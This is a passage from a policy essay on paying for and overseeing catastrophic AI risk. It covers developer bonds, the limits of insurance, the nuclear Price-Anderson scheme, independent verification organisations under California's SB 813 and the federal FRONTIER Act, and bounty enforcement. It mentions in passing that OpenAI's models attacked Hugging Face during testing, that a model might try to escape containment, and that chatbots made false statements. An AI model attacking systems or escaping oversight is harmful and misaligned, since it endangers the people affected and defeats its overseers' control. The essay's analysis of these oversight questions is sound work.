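| | Oil well | Pathogen experiment | AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
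| Duty | Plug the well and restore the site | Contain the agent and account for every sample | Make the model safe, which nobody can fully test |
| Worst cost | Usually $20,000 to $145,000 | A pandemic | Unknown, possibly beyond any payment |
| Release | After the well is plugged | After the samples are destroyed, though published methods remain | Unclear, because copies of the model can last indefinitely |

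The well costs come from a federal estimate that Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) cites, and even the highest was only $603,000. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. With the same 4-point gap in interest rates, an assurance bond of that size would cost a laboratory $400 billion a year. No laboratory could post it, so the requirement would amount to a ban, which a legislature could pass directly if it wanted one.

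Deciding when to return the bond is difficult for AI, even if the model causes no trouble during training. A developer could recover its bond by deleting the model, but it trained the model to use it. If the state returned the money after a year of safe operation, the developer would no longer have that money at stake when a customer found a dangerous use in the second year. If the developer published the model's weights, it could never withdraw them.

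There seems to be no substantial proposal to require AI developers to post bonds. Related proposals rely on government permission or on pressure from business partners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies notify the government before frontier training runs and perhaps later obtain its approval. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) would have funders, insurers and cloud providers deal only with laboratories that accept outside supervision. It also warns that a laboratory ordered to stop could withdraw from its supervision contract or move its work abroad.

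A bond could make withdrawal expensive. The state would have to tie it to duties narrower than making the model safe, such as keeping logs, securing the weights, admitting auditors and stopping when told to. It could then base the amount on what a developer would gain from cheating instead of on the worst disaster. If skipping a required audit saves a developer $30 million and inspectors catch half of such violations, a bond of just over $60 million would deter the violation, at a cost of about $2.4 million a year. The state could return the money once the developer had met all the duties.

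The largest developers could pay a $60 million fine without a bond. For them, the main advantage of a bond is that the state already holds the money if they move or contest the penalty. A bond would matter more for a small company, or for a subsidiary with no assets of its own. It would not help inspectors find the violation in either case.

Officials would also decide when a developer had failed. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) name moral hazard, firms' shortage of cash and legal restrictions as limits of bonds. The state can also create moral hazard, because an agency that keeps forfeited bonds gains by finding violations. Sending the money elsewhere would weaken that incentive.

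Bonds might also push AI development towards the largest companies, as they did with oil drilling in Texas. There the shift reduced harm because the larger drillers had better records and did the same kind of work as the smaller ones. But the largest AI developers train the most capable models, so driving out their smaller competitors could leave the most dangerous work untouched.

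## Losses too large for any single insurer

The largest AI developers could afford a high premium, but they can't find anyone to sell them a large enough policy. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report that they are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Hindustan Times reprinted the report as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

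### Why some risks find no insurer

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million. On average, the insurer pays $100 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, about ten companies claim in a typical year, and the number exceeds twenty less than once in 500 years, so $200 million is enough to pay the claims in almost any year.

Now suppose all the companies rely on one AI model, and only a flaw in that model could cause the losses. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, when all the companies claim at once.

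European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, as Trout explains, so this insurer would need the whole $10 billion. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the cover has to cost about $600 million a year, or six times the expected claims. That is 6 percent of the total policy limits, the bottom of the range that insurers suggested to Trout for catastrophic AI cover. Such a high price doesn't necessarily mean that insurers think a disaster is likely.

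Businesses rely on a handful of AI models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But they cannot price a failure in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Some correlated losses are small enough for insurers to survive. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout estimates that it cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, a loss that didn't lead to large premium increases.

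Insurers also have little history to learn from. Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google, whose AI search summaries falsely stated that the state had sued the solar company. Both disputes began with a false statement by an AI system, but the amount at stake in the second is more than 100,000 times larger.

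Insurers can sometimes price a risk well even when it has a short history. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums for American nuclear plants that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's best-known study had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both figures with the accident record and found that the insurers' was closer.

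Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can handle a risk they know about, even with poor data, but not one they have never considered. Covid-19 fits this pattern. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. The pattern is mildly encouraging for AI, because researchers have already described many of the possible disasters.

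Some losses would be too large for an insurer to cover even if it understood the risks perfectly. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but that surplus also has to cover claims on the country's houses, cars and factories. Trout and colleagues consider losses above roughly $50 billion almost uninsurable in private markets. Catastrophe bonds could raise the limit somewhat by bringing in capital from outside the insurance industry. Investors in these bonds earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

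Insurers often judge a new risk by criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Researchers have since applied them to cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics and climate change, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine criteria outright, CSIS reports. Two were the maximum possible loss and the insurer's ability to see what its client is doing. CSIS describes the third inconsistently, once as the frequency of losses and once as their average size, and insurers lack good data on both.

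### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is covered by ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to remove it.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, published two main forms for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. aicentral explains that form CG 40 47 removes cover for both bodily injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation and copyright claims, while form CG 40 48 removes cover only for advertising injury. A company whose chatbot libels someone would lose its cover under either form, but one whose chatbot injures a customer by giving dangerous instructions would lose it only under CG 40 47. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

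Three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its coverage just because the complaint mentions AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion and only wanted the option. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026.

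Brokers are resisting insurers' moves to exclude AI. In October, Nick Studer, who heads the brokerage arm of Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to leave insurers that did it. Marsh is the world's largest insurance broker, so the threat may slow the exclusions for ordinary businesses, but it does not create cover for a catastrophe. Even policies with silent AI cover almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

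Policies that explicitly cover AI are small. The reinsurer Munich Re sells one that pays up to $50 million if a model performs worse than the insurer and client agreed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also offers up to $50 million. OpenAI had reportedly secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. According to Hindustan Times, insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

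These amounts are consistent with Trout's estimate that the supply of coverage runs out somewhere above $500 million. At 6 to 10 percent of the limit, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, which a leading developer could pay. Coverage is short because insurers are unwilling to risk more capital.

Anthropic echoed insurers' doubts about their capacity in its October 2026 filing to sell shares. National Law Review quotes its warning to potential investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

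Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated. Insurance policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a separate market for AI insurance to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday claims, but the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature, and most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

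### How nuclear power got its insurance

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Utilities refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has extended to 2065. The act splits the cost of an accident into layers. The table shows how this would work for a $20 billion accident, using the approximate current amounts given by Trout and colleagues.

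| Layer | Who pays | Share of a $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | A pool of private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | The operators of every reactor in the country | $13 billion |
| Losses above the cap | The government, if Congress votes the money | $6.5 billion |

Every nuclear operator has to buy primary insurance. American Nuclear Insurers provides it, as a pool that private insurers formed so that none would bear the cost of a whole accident alone. Because the pool has a monopoly on this cover, it can spread the cost of a rare accident over many years of later premiums.

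Congress added the second layer in 1975. Operators pay into it only if the damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds the primary cover, and then they all owe a share. With roughly a hundred reactors in the country, the layer's $13 billion comes to about $130 million per reactor.

This gives operators a strong interest in one another's safety. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to use up the second layer. A company with one reactor then expects to pay $13,000 a year in retrospective premiums for accidents at its own plant, and about $1.3 million for accidents at the other 99 reactors. Almost all of its expected bill under this layer therefore depends on how carefully other companies run their reactors, though an accident at its own plant could also destroy the plant.

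The act also channels liability to the operator. The companies that designed the reactor or made its pumps don't need their own insurance against a meltdown, so insurers can commit all their capacity to one policy instead of dividing it among several companies. But suppliers then have less to fear from lawsuits, so the operator has to use its contracts to make them careful.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

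Liability stops at the top of the second layer, about $13.5 billion. Critics of nuclear power call this cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for the risk above it. With the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a $20 billion accident, the $6.5 billion above the cap makes the subsidy worth $650,000 a year per reactor. If the accident would cost $200 billion, the subsidy is worth about $19 million. Its size therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst accidents could be, which is also the hardest thing to estimate.

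Trout and colleagues reply that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit. That profit doesn't show that the fees were high enough, because the government has never had to pay for a major accident. The fees also had little to do with safety. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more carefully (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*).

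Trout gives a better defence of liability caps in his paper on the nuclear precedent. If the law sets the cap well above what a judgment-proof firm owns and requires the firm to insure up to that amount, victims can collect more than they could under unlimited liability. This argument applies to a utility that owns one or two plants, but not to a company that could have paid more than the cap.

### What the nuclear inspectors do

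The engineers who inspect plants for American Nuclear Insurers share their reports and recommendations with the operators. They also give each site an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to its premium. The ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. This suggests that the inspectors can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

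A pool of insurers was already insuring and monitoring nuclear plants when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Nobody knows how many such accidents would have happened without the pool. After the accident, utilities realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

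The institute works mainly through peer pressure, but it can also take its concerns to a utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one case it showed them the warnings that managers had ignored, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The commission can revoke a plant's licence. Scholars generally consider the institute very effective, though its success depends partly on having a regulator behind it.

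### Adapting the scheme to AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also supports a layered insurance scheme, but warns against closely copying the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law. The United States has about a hundred reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, and a nuclear accident happens at a single site. A flaw in an AI model, by contrast, could cause losses at thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses. Officials would have to decide whether those losses counted as one event and whether the model had caused them.

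#### A mutual owned by developers

Trout's first choice is for the leading developers to insure one another through a mutual. A mutual returns any surplus to its members, so it should charge less than outside insurers. The developers could lend it engineers, who understand the technology better than any insurer, and each developer would get a vote on its competitors' safety rules. A legislature could protect this rule-setting from antitrust law.

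There are too few developers to spread the risk widely. If five of them formed a mutual and each took the $2 billion policy that Trout recommends, the mutual would need $2 billion to pay one claim, or $400 million from each member. If the same weakness, such as a faulty safety technique they all relied on, led to disasters at all five, the mutual would need $10 billion, and each member would in effect be paying its own claim. A mutual of five therefore protects its members well against one firm's mistake but hardly at all against a mistake they all share.

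#### A pool forced on insurers

If developers can't agree on a mutual, Trout would have the state set up a joint underwriting association, which makes insurers cover a risk together. He suggests using the threat of such an association to push developers towards a mutual. Either body would probably have a monopoly, with the dangers of giving one insurer power over an industry.

A pool of insurers can draw on more money than a mutual, and most of its members' other business has little to do with AI. A $20 billion claim would take less than 2 percent of the surplus of American property and casualty insurers. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and probably to invest less in safety. Regulators might also be tempted to hold down its premiums to keep developers in business, and the insurers would then try to recover the difference by charging homeowners and drivers more.

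#### Shared residual liability

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025 that AI developers share liability for whatever the responsible firm cannot pay. Suppose one of five developers causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion. If the other four split the rest equally, each owes $20 billion. Like the second nuclear layer, this would give careful developers a reason to worry about reckless ones.

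Trout doubts that this would be enough alone. Nuclear operators had been liable for retrospective premiums since 1975, but they did not police one another effectively until they had experienced Three Mile Island and begun paying premiums in advance. AI developers would also have less power over a reckless competitor, because no American agency has clear authority to close an AI laboratory, whereas the nuclear institute could take its warnings to a regulator that could close a plant.

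#### The government as insurer of last resort

A government can hardly refuse to help after a great disaster, so in effect it already insures AI developers for free. Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the government would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and the estimated risk, and would cover disasters too large for private insurers. Trout prefers this to Weil's near-miss damages because developers would know the cost in advance.

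The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay them according to a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. If respondents predict that 10 percent of the group will call a disaster likely and 25 percent do, that answer earns a bonus. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so each respondent can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

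Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when setting its fee. But honest experts can still be wrong, and the scoring rule does little to show which honest estimate is right. If experts put the chance that a training run causes a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000, the fee is $10 million, but if they put it at 1 in 1,000, the fee is $1 billion.

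Part of the money would go back to developers for safety research, under a formula that gives more to projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. This is meant to fund research that would benefit every developer but that none would fund alone.

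Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government reinsures private insurers against catastrophic terrorist attacks, which persuaded them to offer terrorism cover again. But Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. CSIS therefore prefers that AI losses be paid in the same order as nuclear losses. Private insurers would cover about $500 million, the industry would fund a pool in the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses above that.

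CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the backstop now but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. The law would have to define which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake. Vague wording in an AI backstop could leave victims waiting just as long for compensation.

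### A loss on the scale of Covid-19

In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly half in lost output and half in deaths and illness. If an AI system helped someone start a similar pandemic, the losses could be as large. The table uses generous assumptions about how much each arrangement could pay.

| Arrangement | Most it could pay | Share of $16 trillion |
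|---|---|---|
| The first two nuclear layers | $13.5 billion | Less than 0.1% |
| A developers' mutual with $20 billion | $20 billion | About 0.1% |
| A pool using the entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | 7% |
| Shared liability, if Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each paid $500 billion | $2 trillion | 12.5% |
| The government | Whatever it could tax or borrow | Unclear |

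The insurers' pool could cover 7 percent of the $16 trillion loss only by leaving nothing for anyone else's claims. The government could raise more, but $16 trillion is more than half of the country's annual output, and the taxpayers would largely be the same people who had suffered the loss. Insurance works by spreading a loss to people who didn't suffer it, and a disaster that hits almost everyone leaves few such people.

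These arrangements could still make such a disaster less likely, but most would charge developers for only a tiny part of the expected loss. If a $16 trillion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $16 billion a year, but a mutual that pays at most $20 billion needs only $20 million a year to cover its share. Trout's government fee could charge the full $16 billion, because the government would not need to hold $16 trillion to charge for the risk.

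A developer that could not pay that bill would have to scale back development. Trout sees this as a reason not to set liability caps far above $200 billion, because he wants to encourage responsible innovation, but a legislature that wants to reduce dangerous development could see it as an advantage of higher caps.

Some harms fall outside all of these schemes, even when they are small enough to pay for. Liability insurance pays only when a court can connect a victim's loss to a defendant. Trout gives the example of the slow closure of American newsrooms, which has many causes and no obvious culprit. Damage from thousands of AI agents interacting in unexpected ways could be just as hard to trace. Trout and colleagues also warn that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if investors panicked and insurers withdrew. Someone who lost a job in that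 downturn would usually be unable to sue anyone for it.

Like an insurance mandate for virus laboratories, these schemes would also miss developers abroad, whose victims might never collect.

The government could charge developers even for the risk of human extinction, but Trout acknowledges that such a fee would be a tax rather than insurance.

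## Private certifiers paid by the firms they inspect

A private body can also inspect AI developers without insuring them. In the best-known version, the government decides how safe AI must be and licenses several private bodies, which compete to check whether developers meet that goal. Recent laws and bills call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO risks its licence instead of its capital, so it could in principle check for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to insure.

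Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the scheme in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. Most governments have hoped that standards bodies such as ISO would supply the details, but ISO's committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. ISO's standard for managing AI systems lets each business set its own objectives for things like fairness. Hadfield and Clark want governments to set those objectives and private regulators to compete to find the best ways of meeting them.

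### From licence to revocation

One proposed example addresses the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks the developer's model to find out what harmful help it will give. A public expert group licenses companies whose tests can justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use the model to make certain toxins. Developers choose among the licensed companies and can switch later. The companies compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on strictness, because each loses its licence if it stops meeting the government's goal.

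Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a voluntary version of the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that join would receive protection from lawsuits.

| Step | Regulatory markets | Ball's private governance |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Government judges whether a private regulator's methods achieve public goals | A government commission judges a certifier's technical skill and independence |
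| Hiring | Compulsory for developers | Voluntary |
| Audit | By whatever methods the private regulator develops | Once a year, against the certifier's published standards |
| Legal benefit | The developer meets its legal duty | Nobody can sue the developer over other people's misuse of its models |
| Revocation | A regulator that misses the government's goals can lose its licence | A negligent certifier can lose its licence, and then all its clients lose their protection |

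Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers likewise can't be responsible for every use of intelligence. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone only carries a scammer's words, while an AI model can write them, and a developer can train the model to refuse.

The protection would not apply to reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. It also covers only misuse by others, so OpenAI would still have been liable for the attack on Hugging Face, which its own models carried out during testing. Ball would accept a weaker version that stops at, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, courts could presume the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

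Even so, a shield can discourage precautions that the certifier doesn't require. If a safety technique would reduce only the harm from users' misuse, a shielded company would save nothing by buying it, so it would do so only if its certifier insisted. The certifier might not know the technique existed.

Hadfield and Clark also hope for a global market. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries, and a developer that passed its tests could sell in all of them, while each country kept its own goals. Developers would then not have to satisfy many different agencies.

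### The first laws

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), dropped the shield and made an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer could show the jury a good audit and still be found liable. The Senate approved the bill 39–0, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026 (LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026)).

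The California law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Newsom also signed a companion bill creating a public registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

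Connecticut acted first, with a pilot scheme that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs, according to Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Their certificates will help companies in court but won't shield them completely. The pilot is part of SB 5, a broad AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed despite a technology trade group's request for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea.

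Legislators have found it harder to make outside checks compulsory. New York and California removed the requirement from their main frontier AI bills before passing them (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*). Illinois kept it, and its annual audits begin in 2028 (Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026)).

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan is good enough.

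An applicant for a licence would send the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. A new official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would approve the plan only after finding it adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Once hired, the IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report from the department. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether those fixes were enough.

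An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model, even if the developer was using it only internally. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The IVO would have much less power over lesser problems. Developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to report, but the bill does not list ignoring an IVO's advice as a finable offence.

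The bill also gives the IVO a political decision, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might have to weigh a model's value to medicine against a small chance that it kills a million people. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to settle such trade-offs and leave only the methods to private regulators.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. The revision would also leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the original bill would block new state rules on audits and incident reports. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States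 Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Why a certifier might go easy on its clients

Weil's main objection to all these schemes is that the developer usually chooses and pays the certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and an agency that graded harshly could lose the business to a more generous one. Weil expects AI certifiers to become lenient in the same way, and thinks competition between them will make the problem worse. California's ban on tying a certifier's pay to its findings doesn't solve this, because a developer that dislikes an honest report can hire someone else the following year.

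The defenders' answer is that the government can revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Suppose a certifier earns the same profit from each of five clients and finds a serious flaw at one of them. If it reports the flaw, it loses that client and a fifth of its profits. If it keeps quiet, it keeps all five clients unless officials find out, in which case it loses everything. Honesty pays only if the chance of losing the licence is above one in five. With *n* equal clients, the chance must be above

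1 ÷ *n*.

A certifier with two clients will be honest only if it believes it has at least a 50% chance of being caught cheating. A certifier with only one client loses all its profits by being honest, so the threat of losing its licence cannot make honesty more profitable than cheating.

This is a serious problem at the frontier, where there are few developers. If five developers shared three certifiers, only a certifier with most of the market would have enough clients for a modest risk of revocation to matter. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share to preserve competition, but in this example a limit would make certifiers less honest.

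Ball tries to give developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. If one developer causes a disaster after a careless audit, the government can revoke the certifier's licence, and the certifier's other clients lose their protection from lawsuits too. But if four of the five leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate to do it.

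Weil replies that officials must understand the technology to catch lenient certifiers. They would have to question certifiers' technical judgments and resist pressure from powerful companies. A government that could do this reliably would have much less need for private certifiers.

Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need their own technical experts, and they blame weak public oversight for the failures of both the rating agencies and the American aviation regulator before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But they argue that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising a thousand companies, and that rival regulators have a reason to expose one another's cheating. The first argument works for ordinary uses of AI. It is weaker for frontier AI, which has so few developers that a government might end up supervising three certifiers instead of five companies.

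How much expertise officials need also depends on the harm. For self-driving cars, they can compare the crash rates of each certifier's clients, but catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. If a lenient certifier's client has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, it has a 99.5 percent chance of going five years without one, which would leave it with the same record as a safe company. Officials therefore have to judge the certifiers' tests directly, as the expert group does in the bioweapons example, so Weil's rejoinder seems right for catastrophic risks.

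The FRONTIER Act includes several protections against leniency. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or approved models without adequate safeguards. An IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it, which would give it a reason to report problems in writing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent.

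But the bill would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The rating agencies had legal protection for their errors too. Immunity might be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, since a small testing company could not pay for a catastrophe. It still removes one of the few ways a careless IVO could lose money.

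A state could instead assign certifiers to developers and pay the certifiers from a levy on the industry. A certifier would then lose no business by refusing to certify a developer. But it would also have less reason to lower its prices or improve its work, which was the purpose of having a market.

### Making the insurer do the checking

Weil wants to keep the private experts but change who pays them. Frontier developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would assess their safety with its own specialists or hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

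Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, but Weil points out that it earned its reputation while working for fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but their customers demand serious testing because they are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, whereas much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the product.

The insurer would set the premium each year from what it can observe before any accident, such as a model's test results, the computing power used to train it and how widely the developer deploys it. It would charge more when it could not judge the risk, which would give developers a reason to disclose information. It would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims.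 Weil says neither task requires officials to know which models are safe.

An insurer can have a much stronger incentive than a certifier to insist that a developer fix a flaw. Suppose the flaw adds a 2 percent chance each year of a $1 billion accident, and whoever checks the developer earns $10 million a year in profit from its business. A certifier that overlooks the flaw keeps the $10 million unless it loses its licence. An insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay an extra $20 million a year, so it would do better to insist on a fix, even if the developer leaves.

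Having money at stake did not make cyber insurers good inspectors, however, and Weil agrees that bearing the risk is not enough by itself. He would also require developers to bear part of each loss and insurers to hold enough capital. Those rules would help, but insurers would still need another way to learn which safeguards work.

For extreme losses, Weil concedes that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Suppose the flaw instead adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, five times as much as before. But an insurer with a $2 billion policy limit expects to pay only $200,000 of that a year, so it would rather keep the client.

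Weil would therefore also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have public officials oversee the risks that premiums don't reflect. If the liability applied only after a catastrophe, the insurer would again be unable to pay, so courts would need to penalise false assessments beforehand. Someone would also have to recognise that an assessment was false. For the largest risks, Weil's plan needs the same public expertise that he says the IVO schemes depend on, though officials would at least have the insurers' assessments to work from.

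He also argues that most precautions that prevent insurable losses reduce catastrophic risk too. Better containment and closer monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they would also matter if a more dangerous model tried to escape. The overlap is weaker for biological weapons. An insurer that mainly covers losses from hacking and fraud has little reason to test whether a model can help someone make a toxin, so a specialist IVO may be more useful there.

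Weil thinks Congress could adopt his plan by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers (IVOs) and federal oversight. The insurer, rather than the developer, could hire the IVO. Congress would also have to reconsider the IVOs' immunity from lawsuits, because an insurer that did its own checking under an IVO licence could otherwise claim that immunity.

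## Rewards for informers and private prosecutors

A bounty hunter may be an employee who sends in a tip or an outsider who sues. Bounty hunters are paid only if they report a violation, whereas a certifier that reports one may lose a client.

The economic argument for bounties began as a response to bribery. Suppose a salaried inspector discovers that a laboratory has run a banned experiment, for which the fine is $40 million. The inspector earns nothing extra by reporting it, so even a modest bribe is tempting, and the laboratory would pay a large one. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed letting private enforcers keep the fines instead. An enforcer entitled to $40 million would refuse any smaller bribe, and the laboratory would gain nothing by paying that much for silence. Enforcers who lost a case would have to reimburse the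 defendant's legal costs, which would discourage baseless accusations.

### How large should the bounty be?

A state that sets a very high fine usually does so to save money on detection. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, pointed out that this plan fails if private enforcers keep the fine, because a higher fine makes each conviction worth more and attracts more enforcers. They concluded that private enforcers would spend too much on catching people.

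*Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (Polinsky 1979) showed that private enforcers could also do too little. To illustrate the model with round numbers, a hundred laboratories could each run a banned experiment. Their gains from it would be spread evenly from zero to $40 million, and none can pay a fine above $40 million. Each percentage point added to the chance of detection costs $8 million, however many laboratories break the rule, and deters one more laboratory.

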